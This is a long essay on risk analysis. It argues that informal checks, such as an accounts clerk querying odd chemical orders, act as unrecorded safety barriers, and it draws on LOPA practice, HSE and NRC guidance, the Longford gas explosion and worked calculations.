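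The error may not have been a one-off. Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion each that year, according to ThinkAdvisor (2025), which cites the same Financial Times investigation. Suppose two people each miss one error in 100, independently. Both will miss one in 10,000, so a bank whose staff make 10,000 typing errors a year should expect one to get past them. Nobody outside Citigroup can tell whether its checks are better or worse than this, because the reports count the near misses but not the errors that the first two people caught.

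### How much second checks catch

Stories like these cannot provide a pass-through probability, because we hear about a sanctions review when it stops a billion-dollar theft but not when it stops nothing. To estimate that probability, we need studies that also count the errors people miss. The best of these come from hospitals, where nurses often have to check each other's work when giving medicines.

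Koyama and colleagues (2020) reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* and rated only three as good. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the check. In the studies that reported it, nurses double-checked between 52 and 97 per cent of the doses they were supposed to. No study examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence to say that two checkers were better than one.

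In a later, larger study, *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), Westbrook and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in an Australian hospital. A reviewer who did not know which doses had a second check then compared the observers' notes with the medical records to find errors. The hospital required a second check for 3,563 of the doses. For 92.5 per cent of these doses, the second nurse checked but already knew something that could influence the result, such as the first nurse's answer. Only 36 of these doses, or 1 per cent, got a fully independent check.

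Where the hospital required a double-check, it made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 0.89 times as high with the check as without it (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the true effect could be a useful reduction or a slight increase. Where the check was optional, nurses chose to do it for about a quarter of doses, and the odds of an error were 0.71 times as high with it (0.54 to 0.95). Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per thousand doses.

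The nurses hardly ever checked independently, so these figures are not evidence that independent checking fails. They do show that a rule requiring a second check can produce something much weaker than an independent one. The result for optional checks is encouraging, but nurses who volunteer for a check may already be more careful, or may pick cases where they have a real doubt. An observational study cannot separate these explanations. Still, people may well catch more errors when they have a reason to check than when they check only because a form requires two signatures.

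Swain and Guttmann warned in *A Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis* (1983) that people who check each other's work are less independent than they look. McLeod (2016) says in *Issues In Assuring Human Controls in Layers-of-Defences Strategies* that companies still often overlook this warning. The people involved may be equally tired, have the same training, or stand to earn the same bonus for finishing early.

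In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on guarding nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that extra checkers can make things worse for three reasons. An added guard may cause a failure that defeats the other safeguards, for example if the guard is a thief. People who know that others are on duty may do less themselves, which Sagan calls social shirking. Managers who feel well protected may take greater risks.

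Adding a second checker can help very little, or even make a plant less safe, if both checkers shirk. Suppose one careful checker misses 10 per cent of errors. Two equally careful, independent checkers would miss 1 per cent. If each of them relaxes and misses 30 per cent, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent, which is barely better than one careful checker. If each misses 40 per cent, together they miss 16 per cent, and the plant would be safer with one careful checker. The break-even point is √0.1, or about 32 per cent each. This assumes that their failures are still independent, so the real break-even point is probably lower.

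Shirking can happen but is not inevitable, and Sagan's examples do not show how common it is. It also works differently for incidental barriers. A gate technician who has never heard of the clerk's phone calls can hardly relax because of them. But if the safety manager announces that accounts now looks out for wrong chemicals, the technician might start to skip samples when the queue is long.

Many software companies require a manager or committee outside the team to approve each change before it goes live. DORA, a research programme that Google now owns, has surveyed software professionals for years about how they work and how often their changes cause failures. Its founders, Forsgren, Humble and Kim, report in *Accelerate* (2018), which draws on more than 23,000 survey responses, that teams with external approval released changes more slowly and less often, took longer to recover from failures,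 and had changes fail no less often. DORA's 2019 survey again found no evidence that formal external approval reduced failures. Respondents who needed it for significant changes were 2.6 times as likely to be in the group with the worst overall performance.

That last figure overstates the case against approvals, because DORA's measure of performance includes speed, and an approval step inevitably takes time. The finding about failures is more relevant here, but it relies on what people said about their own teams, and companies with fragile systems may be the ones that add committees. The surveys also count ordinary failures, so they could easily fail to show the benefit of a committee that prevents one disaster every ten years. Still, if outside approvers routinely caught a large share of bad changes, some difference should probably have appeared. DORA recommends that a teammate review each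 change instead, since a teammate knows the code.

People who review AI output face a similar difficulty, made worse because the output often looks convincing. In a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases contained planted errors. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. All of the doctors had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice. The trial was small and used a model that is now old, and newer models make different mistakes, but it does show that doctors let through some errors they might have avoided on their own.

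People who review algorithms' decisions catch some errors in real use but miss many. An audit of fraud accusations by Michigan's unemployment agency found that 93 per cent of the fully automated ones were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those that a person had reviewed.

A check designed for safety can fail as badly as a sign-off meant for accounting. McLeod describes a team pumping nitrogen into a chamber, built for pressures of up to 350 pounds per square inch, at the end of a pipeline. A valve that they thought was open was closed. The pressure rose so fast that the needle of the gauge, which went up to only 100, swung round to zero. The team concluded that no gas was flowing and asked for more, and the chamber gave way within two minutes. They had held a safety review before starting but had not identified the danger, and the usual instruction to stop if in doubt didn't help because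 nobody was in doubt.

Whether a sign-off stops an error seems to depend on whether the person signing sees information that would reveal the error, reaches a judgement without copying somebody else's, and can stop the action in time. A budget approval may meet all three conditions, while a required safety check may meet none. Classifying a check as "designed" or "incidental" therefore doesn't establish how many errors it stops, and an analyst has to measure that separately.

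## Why risk analyses leave incidental barriers out

Chemical and oil companies often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide whether they have enough barriers against a hazard. LOPA counts only barriers that pass certain tests. The accounts clerk doesn't pass them, so an analyst who follows the usual rules never measures how many errors the clerk stops. There are good reasons to leave the clerk out of the calculation, but they don't justify leaving the clerk out of the records.

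### How LOPA works

In December 2005 a storage tank overflowed at Buncefield, a fuel depot north of London, and about 300 tonnes of petrol escaped before the vapour ignited and exploded. The Process Safety Leadership Group, made up of regulators, companies and trade unions, later wrote detailed advice on applying LOPA to such tanks. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published this in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), and its *LOPA* course for engineers still refers to the advice.

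The analyst starts with one harmful outcome, such as a worker at the chemical plant dying of chlorine poisoning after acid enters the bleach tank. The next step is to list the initiating events that could lead to it, including the typing of a wrong product code. For each initiating event, the analyst lists everything that might reduce the risk, decides which items deserve a number, and multiplies:

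frequency of harm = *f* × *e* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ × *m*

As before, *f* is the initiating event frequency and each *p* is the pass-through probability of a barrier. The new factor *e* is the probability of an enabling condition, a circumstance that must be present for the initiating event to cause harm. For example, a broken level gauge can make a tank overflow only while somebody is filling it. The factor *m* is a conditional modifier, the probability of another circumstance that the harm depends on, such as a person being nearby. There can be several of each. The analyst adds the results for all initiating events and compares the total with a limit.

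Suppose people at the plant type a dangerous wrong code twice a year, and the tank always contains bleach. The gate technician misses one wrong tanker in ten, and the interlock fails one time in a hundred. In a quarter of chlorine releases, somebody is close enough to die. The frequency of fatal accidents is 2 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0005 per year, or one in 2,000 years. If the company's limit is one in 10,000 years, the plant needs another barrier that lets through no more than one wrong delivery in five.

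The clerk, with a pass-through probability of 0.8, does not qualify as such a barrier. In the simplest kind of LOPA, analysts also round each factor to a power of ten, and 0.8 rounds to 1. Including the clerk would therefore not change the calculated risk, even if the clerk passed every test.

### The clerk takes the tests

To count in a LOPA, a safeguard has to be effective, independent and auditable. Engineers call one that passes an independent protection layer.

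An effective layer can detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time without help from another layer. A high-level alarm on a tank is incomplete by this standard, because somebody still has to interpret it and close a valve. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, summarises the requirement as "detect – think – do" and notes that companies often claim credit for people who only detect. The clerk meets most of the requirement by noticing an odd price and ringing the department, but somebody there still has to recognise the mistake and cancel the order. If the person who answers the phone typed the code and is sure it's right, the acid will still be sent.

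Independence means that a layer shares no parts with the initiating event or with another layer. For checks by people, HSE tells analysts to ask why the checker should spot an error that the first person missed. For example, an operator may have to open a valve and a supervisor may have to check it. If the operator forgets the valve, perhaps nobody will call the supervisor. If the operator opens the wrong valve and shows it to the supervisor, the supervisor will confirm that it is open. If the valve is only partly open and this isn't visible, the supervisor is no more likely to notice than the operator was.

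The clerk is fairly good at catching the error here, because the clerk looks at the price and at last week's deliveries, which the typist probably did not. The gate technician could easily do worse. A technician who compares the sample with the delivery note, instead of with what belongs in the tank, will find the acid listed on the note and miss the error.

However, Chambers gives three situations in which HSE would not accept a person as an independent layer: the person acts through equipment that belongs to another layer, relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm display, or has other demands on their time. The third applies to the clerk, who has two hundred other demands at the end of the financial year.

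The clerk fails the last test, auditability, outright. The company must be able to say how a layer's performance could get worse, what to inspect to make sure that it hasn't, how often, and how to confirm that the inspections happen. For people, HSE suggests looking at training records, running exercises and finding some equivalent of a machine's functional test. Nobody at the plant could answer any of these questions about the clerk's phone calls. The finance department audits the budget approval, but it looks for overspending and missing signatures.

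HSE is equally strict about cross-checks, in which one person verifies another's work. A company can claim credit for a cross-check only if a standard operating procedure requires it and somebody keeps proper records. It can claim none for field operators' occasional glances at tank levels, although HSE accepts that these may reduce the risk a little. If there is any doubt about a check, the company should claim no credit for it.

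A check can pass these tests whatever its original purpose. HSE lists customs verification of tank dips, which are measurements of how much liquid is in a tank, among the outside checks that may reduce the risk of an overflow. Customs checks exist to collect the right duty, but a wrong dip could also lead an operator to pump in more petrol than the tank can hold. A tax check can therefore be credited as protection against an explosion if it is a formal requirement, works independently and leaves records.

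Other versions of the rules do consider purpose. Chambers describes operator cross-checks as layers designed to stop initiating events from becoming dangerous. *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a technical note from the consultancy Primatech, lists seven attributes proposed by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body. They include protection against unauthorised changes and a formal review before any authorised change. Companies may add further criteria, such as "specificity", which means that somebody designed the layer to be a safeguard. A company that adopts specificity would have to exclude the customs check even if it worked well.

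### The argument for exclusion

The reasoning behind these rules can be set out in four steps:

1. A barrier should lower the calculated risk only if the plant can depend on it.
2. A company can show that a barrier is dependable only if someone has specified what it must do, someone is responsible for it, and someone tests it.
3. Nobody specifies, owns or tests incidental barriers.
4. Therefore incidental barriers should not lower the calculated risk.

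The first step is hard to dispute, because companies base decisions on the result. If an optimistic analyst assumed that the clerk stops nine wrong orders in ten, the calculated frequency at the plant would fall from one fatal accident in 2,000 years to one in 20,000. The plant would then meet its limit, and the company would have no reason to buy another barrier. Counting a barrier that doesn't work may therefore lead to a death, which is worse than the unnecessary spending that may follow from leaving out one that works.

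Analysts tend to be optimistic about people. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009), written after the Buncefield explosion, collected data from 15 LOPA studies of fuel tanks and examined seven of them in detail. Human factors dominated a number of the figures in every study. Some analysts had split an initiating event into several smaller errors and multiplied their probabilities as if the errors were independent, which could make the event look unrealistically rare. HSE's list of common failings, drawn from the same review, includes using error rates that are too low for people and counting the benefit of human tasks twice. If analysts overrate operators whose job is to watch the tank, they would probably also overrate people who act as incidental barriers, such as accounts staff.

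The second step is more open to challenge. HSE rejects the argument from past performance when companies make it about machines, although a log showing ten years of orders corrected by the clerk would surely be evidence of something. Analysts may not assume that an ordinary process control system fails dangerously less often than about once in eleven years, even if the plant's own records suggest a lower rate, unless the company designs and runs the whole system to the standard for safety equipment. One reason is that people may make small changes to an ordinary system without much scrutiny. The clerk's log has the same weakness. It covers only past work, and the clerk, the form or the workload could change next month without anybody reviewing the effect on safety.

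This seems a good reason not to use the log to justify a large reduction in the calculated risk. It is a less convincing reason to treat the log as worthless, and a more detailed risk assessment could give an uncertain barrier a range of values.

The third step is the weakest because it isn't always true. The customs check is an incidental barrier against overflow when the company first carries it out, but it already has a procedure, people responsible for it and records. Those people specified it for tax reasons, but the written requirements may happen to meet safety needs too. If the company then relies on the check in its LOPA and maintains it partly for that reason, the check becomes a designed barrier. The argument therefore holds for the clerk, and presumably for most incidental barriers, but it depends on how people manage a barrier, not on why they introduced it.

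Sklet worried instead that a wide definition turns almost everything into a barrier. At the plant, it would include the steep access road, which gives the gate technician a few more minutes with each tanker, the supplier's occasional acid shortages, and the chance that a driver remembers this tank usually takes bleach. An analyst who listed everything like this would soon have a hundred entries, and a reader might miss the interlock among them. Rig owners have struggled with the same problem. In a report on good practice, the Norwegian Shipowners' Association lists what barriers are and how to identify them among the basic questions that have confused the industry, and warns that being too general can add to the confusion.

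A long list is a drawback, but an analyst can shorten it by leaving out whatever makes little difference to the risk. That would remove the steep road but not necessarily the clerk, who stops a fifth of the wrong orders.

### Unintended protection that analysts do count

LOPA already includes some unintended protection through conditional modifiers. HSE defines these as factors that are either outside the site's operation, such as the weather, or part of its general design but not specific to preventing an overflow, such as shift patterns. The Buncefield vapour cloud built up in calm, stable air. A stronger wind would have dispersed it faster, so wind counts as an incidental barrier. HSE lets analysts include the probability of calm weather, suggests treating winds below 2 metres per second as calm, and warns against finer distinctions because such light winds are hard to measure reliably.

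The chance that nobody is in the danger area works in a similar way. A worker whose patrol passes the tank for one hour in eight faces less risk than one who sits beside it, even if the manager who planned the route considered only distance. HSE applies the same principles of effectiveness, independence and auditability to these factors. The analyst can't assume that the area is probably empty if operators have to be at the tank whenever it is filling, or if the company sends people to investigate a suspected leak. For nearby homes, HSE tells analysts to assume that everyone is in, since the dangerous weather comes mostly at night.

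Enabling conditions also depend mostly on how people happen to run a site. A tank may be safe from overflowing because deliveries are usually small or its level is usually low. HSE accepts these as legitimate factors but warns against taking too much credit for them, because a busier year could change them.

Nuclear engineers treat ordinary equipment differently depending on the purpose of the analysis. To demonstrate that a reactor can withstand the accidents its designers planned for, they generally count only equipment that meets special safety standards. Their probabilistic risk models are supposed to be realistic, so these can also include equipment installed to generate electricity, such as the main pumps that supply water to the steam generators and can help remove heat from the reactor after a shutdown.

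Although nobody owns or designed the wind, analysts can include it because weather stations have measured it for decades and no manager can remove it to save money. They have no such measurements for the clerk, whose job a manager could cut.

### Crediting and recording

The argument for exclusion supports only using 1 for the clerk, which means giving no credit. An analyst can still list the clerk, since a list can include items that have no effect on the calculation.

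Engineers already have a category for such items. In LOPA, the analyst first lists safeguards, and only those that pass the tests count as independent protection layers. Bunn, Dunford and Marshall (2025), HSE inspectors who specialise in offshore human factors, make a similar distinction in *Understanding and managing the non-technical elements of the major accident barrier model*. They still recognise part of a barrier that has no performance standard (a statement of what it must do and how well), but in their view it loses credibility and may be "more of a safeguard in practice".

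HSE also asks companies to record facts that are not barriers. If an analysis assumes that a tank is filling for a tenth of the year, the report should include that assumption so that someone can later check whether it is still true. The report could include the budget approval for the same reason.

Norway has required oil companies to know their barriers since at least Havtil's *The Management Regulations* (2001). The rule also requires them to know which barriers are out of order, so that they can repair them or make up for their absence. The guidance to the current version of the regulations, Havtil's *Barriers*, now defines barriers as measures "intended" to prevent or limit harm, so companies need not list the clerk. Yet they seem to have the same reason to know about the clerk as about any other barrier. The plant can take more samples at the gate when the interlock is out of service,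 but if the clerk is on holiday and a temporary worker approves everything, nobody at the plant realises that there is anything to make up for.

The clerk can still affect the calculation when the records leave the clerk out. HSE prefers analysts to use a site's own data where possible. If the analyst takes the initiating event frequency from a count of wrong tankers at the gate, the clerk's phone calls have already lowered it. The company has then given the clerk credit without testing the clerk or mentioning the accounts department in the analysis.

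Recording the clerk as an incidental barrier carries some risk of the shirking that Sagan describes. A note that the plant takes no credit for the clerk should make this less likely.

### Habits that keep the clerk off the list

If the argument for exclusion doesn't explain why the clerk is missing from the records, ordinary working habits probably do.

Analysts often begin with drawings and written procedures. Chambers warns that LOPA teams make false assumptions about operators when they work only from their desks and don't find out how people carry out the tasks. HSE wants the team to include people who know what happens on the site, which may differ from what the designer or the managers intended. Even so, Bunn and colleagues report that companies commonly use their own procedures to list safety-critical tasks. Those procedures are unlikely to include the one for approving budgets, and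 the phone calls are not in any procedure.

Even the human barriers that companies intended often get little attention. Bunn and colleagues report that in the offshore companies they inspected, equipment usually had performance standards, but the tasks people must perform to make a barrier work generally did not. Norwegian inspectors found similar gaps, although Norway's rules explicitly cover people and tasks as well as equipment. An accounts clerk on land who acts as a barrier without anyone having intended it is even less likely to be noticed. Chambers adds that engineers' need to put a number on human reliability can distract them from looking for barriers against human error.

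The clerk's phone calls are even harder to find because no incident report follows them. According to *Recovery uncovered*, a thesis on how chemical plant workers recover from failures, people who manage safety have traditionally concentrated on preventing failures and paid less attention to what workers do between a failure and its consequences. The clerk's work falls in that period.

The people who are responsible for the check are also unlikely to be at the meeting. HSE sensibly wants the people who fill a fuel tank to contribute to its LOPA. But few people would think to invite somebody from finance or the legal department, and staff there would have little reason to think they knew anything about chlorine. Consultants carried out most of the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, and a consultant who visits for a few days is even less likely to hear about the clerk.

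It is hard to say how often analysts overlook checks of this kind. The review by Chambers and colleagues is the nearest thing to a survey, but its summary covers poor data, hidden dependence and missing supporting information, not informal checks that analysts left out. The explanations given here are plausible, but without such data nobody can yet rank them by importance.

The last chance to notice an incidental barrier is when somebody proposes to remove it. Many companies require a risk review, known in industry as management of change, before they alter equipment, staffing or procedures. In practice, a new valve is much more likely to trigger a review than a new approval form. HSE warns that a site's reviews may not cover changes in the number of deliveries or their usual size, even though the risk calculation may depend on both. It also warns that informal checks can change over time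 without any review. If the chemical plant replaced its interlock, an engineer would have to explain why the new one was as good as the old, but if it replaced the clerk with software, the finance department would probably ask only whether the software could do the calculations.

### Esso's engineers at Longford

Such a change happened at Esso's gas plant at Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria. Engineers based in the nearby town of Sale used to work at the plant every day. In 1992 Esso moved them to Melbourne, about two hours' drive away, as part of a restructuring.

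On 25 September 1998, pumps that circulated warm oil through part of the plant stopped, and the operators did not restart them for hours. A heat exchanger that normally ran at about 100°C cooled, possibly to −48°C, which made its steel brittle. When warm oil flowed in again, the exchanger cracked. The escaping gas caught fire, killing two workers and injuring eight. Victoria's homes and factories lost their gas supply.

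A Royal Commission investigated, and a coroner later drew on its report in *Inquest into the deaths of Peter Brubeck Wilson and John Francis Lowery*. The Commission concluded that the engineers' move had a lasting effect on how people ran the plant. Operators no longer picked up technical knowledge by working alongside engineers, and the engineers lost close familiarity with the plant. The engineers could still telephone or visit, but they had fewer chances for the "informal exchanges" through which vital information often passes.

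Esso did not assess the risks of moving its engineers to another office beforehand. A passage from the Commission's report, quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (1999), describes the move as a permanent change to operating practices and says that Esso's own approach to managing change called for a risk assessment first. Esso therefore already had the rule it needed, but someone had to recognise that it applied to the move.

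The move weakened both a designed barrier and an incidental one. The designed barrier was surveillance, one of the engineers' official tasks, in which they checked that operators kept the plant within safe limits. The engineers' everyday conversations with operators are better described as an incidental barrier, because the two groups presumably talked mainly to get their work done.

Esso told the Commission that the move had nothing to do with the accident. A data system gave the engineers in Melbourne current and past readings from the plant, but it drew on the computerised controls, which recorded only about 30 per cent of the instruments in that part of the plant. The plant manager was also an engineer, but he was away on the day of the accident. The data system partly replaced the surveillance in the engineers' job description, but it could not replace the conversations in which an operator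 might have mentioned something odd or an engineer might have explained why cold steel is dangerous.

Esso also cut the number of supervisors and stopped expecting them to be in the plant all the time. The Commission thought this change also needed a risk assessment, which might have exposed gaps in what the operators knew. It could not easily judge how far the change had contributed to the accident.

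The same caution applies to the engineers. Six years passed between their move and the explosion, and there were other serious failings. Esso had not trained its operators for a loss of warm oil, and it never carried out a detailed hazard study it had planned for that part of the plant. The Commission was sure that the study would have revealed the danger. It is much less certain that an engineer on site would have recognised it in time. According to the judge who later sentenced Esso for safety offences, the only person there who recognised it was a maintenance fitter who had learned about the danger in the Navy. He saw the frozen equipment and left just before the explosion.

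## When the omission distorts the risk estimate

Engineers call an assumption conservative if it makes the calculated risk higher than a realistic assumption would. Leaving the accounts clerk out of the calculation should overestimate the risk, because it ignores a working barrier. Overestimating is a safe error for some decisions, but not when the company is deciding whether to replace the clerk with software. In some analyses, the omission doesn't make the estimate too high.

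### Two ways to count wrong orders

Let *f* be the number of wrong orders that reach the clerk each year and *q* the clerk's pass-through probability. The gate check and the interlock have pass-through probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. If the barriers fail independently, acid enters the bleach tank *f* × *q* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ times a year.

The clerk has so far stopped only one wrong order in five. The effect is easier to see with a clerk who stops nine in ten. Suppose *f* = 10, *q* = 0.1, *p*₁ = 0.1 and *p*₂ = 0.01. The accident frequency is then 0.001 per year, or one accident in 1,000 years. If software that checks only the budget replaces the clerk, *q* becomes 1 and the frequency rises to 0.01 per year, or one accident in 100 years.

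In Case A, the analyst counts wrong orders before the clerk sees them, perhaps by having someone recheck a sample of forms, and leaves the clerk out of the calculation. The estimate is 10 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01, which is ten times too high while the clerk works there and correct afterwards. Because the analyst gets 0.01 both times, they report that the software makes no difference to the risk, although the risk has risen tenfold.

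In Case B, the analyst takes the frequency from records at the gate, where about one wrong delivery arrives by tanker each year. The estimate is 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, which is right because the clerk has already reduced ten wrong orders a year to one. Without the clerk, ten wrong deliveries arrive each year, but an analyst who keeps using the old records still gets 0.001, which is ten times too low.

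An analyst who knows about the clerk can also go wrong by using the gate records and then multiplying by the clerk's 0.1, which counts the clerk twice.

| Method | Accidents per year with the clerk | Accidents per year without the clerk | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.001 | 0.01 | Tenfold |
| Case A: orders counted before the clerk, clerk left out | 0.01 | 0.01 | None |
| Case B: old gate records, clerk left out | 0.001 | 0.001 | None |
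| Old gate records, clerk counted twice | 0.0001 | 0.001 | Tenfold |

A careful correction can turn Case A into Case B. Suppose a new analyst notices that the calculation uses ten wrong orders a year when only one reaches the gate, and changes the figure to one. The estimate becomes accurate, but it no longer has the margin that would have covered the loss of the clerk.

### Limits, increases and priorities

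Case A works well if the company only wants to know whether the risk is below a limit. Suppose it accepts one accident in 50 years, or 0.02 per year. The estimate of 0.01 meets that limit without crediting the clerk, so the plant will still meet it after the clerk leaves. Crediting the clerk could have led the company to accept a less reliable gate check. With a gate technician who misses three wrong tankers in ten, the accident frequency would be 0.003 per year with the clerk, well within the limit, but 0.03 without the clerk, which exceeds it.

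A company that stays within its limit may still have made a bad decision. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also wants changes in risk from any modification to remain as low as reasonably practicable, according to its guide for inspectors, *Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2019). On that principle, the chemical plant would need a reason for accepting a tenfold increase even if the resulting risk is tolerable. But managers whose calculation omits the increase won't look for a reason to accept it or a cheap way to avoid it.

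The omission can also distort priorities while the clerk is still there. Suppose a forklift truck pierces one of the tanks 0.005 times a year. In Case A, mixing acid and bleach appears to be twice as frequent, so the company spends its safety budget on the interlock. The forklift accident is actually five times as frequent as the mixing.

### Nuclear guidance on conservative estimates

Reactor operators often ask to relax a requirement, so nuclear regulators have thought about this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) considers both the total risk and the increase. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), an operator estimates how much a change would raise the frequency of reactor core damage. NRC will consider an increase below one in a million per year without requiring a calculation of the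 total. For an increase between one in a million and one in 100,000, the operator must reasonably show that the total is below one in 10,000. NRC would not normally consider an increase above one in 100,000. It treats these boundaries as approximate and also considers defence in depth and safety margins.

Suppose a reactor's risk model omits a check that keeps the frequency of core damage at 2 in a million per year, and that the frequency would be 20 in a million without it. Removing the check would add 18 in a million, an increase so large that the NRC would not normally consider a request for the change. The model gives 20 in a million both before and after the removal, so the operator can sincerely report no increase.

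NRC's other expectations should make this less likely. The model should realistically reflect how people run the plant, including what the operator does voluntarily. If a change doesn't correspond to anything in the model, the operator should revise the model or assess the effect qualitatively. NRC also wants operators to consider the original reasons for the requirements that a change affects. Considering those reasons would protect a designed barrier whose purpose the staff have forgotten, such as the chemical plant's hose couplings, but it could mislead an operator about an incidental barrier such as the budget approval, which was originally meant to control spending.

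*Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), NRC's companion guide (NUREG-1855), warns that conservative assumptions in one part of a model can mask the significance of another part, particularly when analysts use the model to rank risks. Models of reactor fires, for example, don't always credit all the equipment that could limit the damage, because analysts would have to locate more cables to know which equipment a fire would disable.

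Drouin and colleagues accept such simplifications if the model can still show the effect of the change under review. Most models leave out pipe failures, but an operator deciding which pipes to inspect can use other components on the same stretch of pipe as stand-ins. An analyst at the chemical plant could similarly represent the loss of the clerk as an increase in wrong tankers at the gate, but only after learning that the clerk stops some of them.

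British guidance is similar. ONR accepts conservative analysis for showing that risks are low or finding which risks need a closer look, but warns that it could severely compromise decisions that depend on the risk model. The Safety Case Forum, a group of British nuclear operators, accepts conservatism that merely saves effort. Its *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015) recommends treating every sealed radioactive source as if it were as strong as the strongest one, as long as this causes no problems. Leaving the clerk out of the analysis might cause no problems for years, until somebody proposes to automate the approval.

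El-Shanawany (2014), in *Understanding Relative Risk*, works through the arithmetic for barriers that analysts include but underrate. In his example, two independent barriers protect a system and each really fails one time in 1,000, but a cautious analyst assumes one time in 100. The table shows what happens when engineers take one barrier out of service for maintenance:

| Assumption | Both barriers fail | The remaining barrier fails | Ratio |
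|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious (0.01 each) | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Realistic (0.001 each) | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |

The cautious analyst therefore underestimates the relative effect of maintenance by a factor of ten, which El-Shanawany calls hidden optimism. If maintenance takes 12 hours a year, those hours account for 12 per cent of the year's risk on the cautious figures and 58 per cent on the realistic ones.

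His conclusion depends on measuring the increase as a ratio. The cautious analyst overestimates the absolute increase, at about 0.0099 instead of 0.0010, because the remaining barrier also looks worse than it is. A company that compares absolute increases with a limit would therefore still be cautious. Leaving a barrier out of the analysis is worse, because the calculation then shows no increase when the barrier is removed, so both the ratio and the difference are wrong.

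### Protection hidden in the initiating event

In LOPA, Case B arises when the initiating event frequency already reflects a barrier. *LOPA in Action* (Bridges and Casarez, 2020), a conference paper by two process safety consultants, includes a worksheet for large storage spheres. One initiating event, expected 0.01 times a year, is an operator failing to switch away from a sphere that is running low. The safeguards column lists a level display with an alarm, and the practice of drawing from two spheres at once. Bridges and Casarez note beside each that it is not an independent protection layer because it is "part of the cause". Presumably 0.01 is already the frequency for an operator who has the display and a second sphere, so crediting either would count it twice.

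Bridges and Casarez say that many companies track their protection layers but not their initiating events. They consider this a mistake, because letting an initiating event become more frequent is no different from letting a protection layer fail. The chemical plant figures support this view. In Case B, losing the clerk raises the frequency at the gate from 1 to 10 a year and the accident frequency to 0.01 a year. If the clerk stayed and the technician stopped taking samples, the accident frequency would also be 1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year.

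Another of Bridges and Casarez's rules could mislead people who read it alone. It allows a company to run a safeguard to failure, meaning without maintenance, if the safeguard is not a protection layer and does not support one. That is reasonable for a safeguard that has no effect on the calculation, but in Case B the clerk affects it through the initiating event frequency. Bridges and Casarez also require companies to maintain whatever causes an initiating event and to prove that the stated frequency is right, which should protect the clerk. But a manager who sees only "not a protection layer" beside the budget approval could easily conclude that the plant can do without it.

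An advantage of Case B is that new records can expose the error. The chance of three or more wrong tankers in any three months is about 0.2 per cent with the clerk in place and about 46 per cent without. A supervisor who kept counting would therefore probably notice within the first year, whereas the accident might not happen for a century. The NRC makes this kind of monitoring one of its five principles for changes at reactors, and wants signs of trouble to appear long before anyone is harmed. But at the chemical plant, somebody would have to know to watch the gate records after a change in the accounts office.

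### More orders and better software

Automation usually changes more than the clerk's part of the calculation. Let *f*′ be the number of wrong orders per year after the change and *q*′ the pass-through probability of whatever replaces the clerk. If the gate check and the interlock stay the same, their probabilities cancel:

accident frequency after ÷ accident frequency before = (*f*′ × *q*′) ÷ (*f* × *q*)

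The plant becomes safer only if *f*′ × *q*′ is less than *f* × *q*, which in this example is 10 × 0.1 = 1 wrong order a year.

Departments that no longer wait for approval may order smaller loads more often. If they place five times as many orders and make mistakes at the same rate, *f*′ is 50. With nothing to replace the clerk's phone calls, the accident frequency is 50 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.05, or one accident in 20 years. That is fifty times the original frequency, although smaller loads might release less chlorine each time.

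The company could add a software check that compares the product code on each order with a list of what the department is allowed to buy. But if the ordering system takes its codes from the same list, and somebody has entered the acid code under bleach, every wrong order will match. For errors of this kind, *q*′ is close to 1 however reliably the software compares the codes. A check against a separately maintained record of what each tank contains would be more likely to catch them.

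Better ordering software could also prevent mistakes at the source, for example by showing product names instead of codes. If nothing replaces the clerk, the software has to cut wrong orders to a tenth of their former number to keep the risk the same. Software that prevents four out of five mistakes leaves two wrong orders a year where the clerk let through one, so accidents become twice as frequent. If the number of orders also rises fivefold, the error rate per order has to fall to a fiftieth of what it was. A plant that goes from 2,000 orders a year to 10,000 would have to reduce its mistakes from one in 200 orders to one in 10,000.

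The same software looks much better with the original clerk, who stops only one wrong order in five. That clerk lets through eight wrong orders a year, so reducing them to two cuts accidents by three quarters. The turning point is a clerk with a pass-through probability of 0.2, so the company only needs to know whether its clerk misses more or less than a fifth of the wrong orders.

### Where the simple model breaks down

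Usually nobody has measured *q*, but an analyst who has counted wrong orders before they reach the clerk can still bound the increase. Removing the clerk adds *f* × (1 − *q*) × *p*₁ × *p*₂ accidents a year, which cannot exceed *f* × *p*₁ × *p*₂, or 0.01. The analyst in Case A used this same figure for the existing risk, and so already had a cautious estimate of the increase but applied it to the wrong question. For today's risk, the cautious assumption is that the clerk catches no wrong orders, but for the effect of removal it is that the clerk catches all of them.

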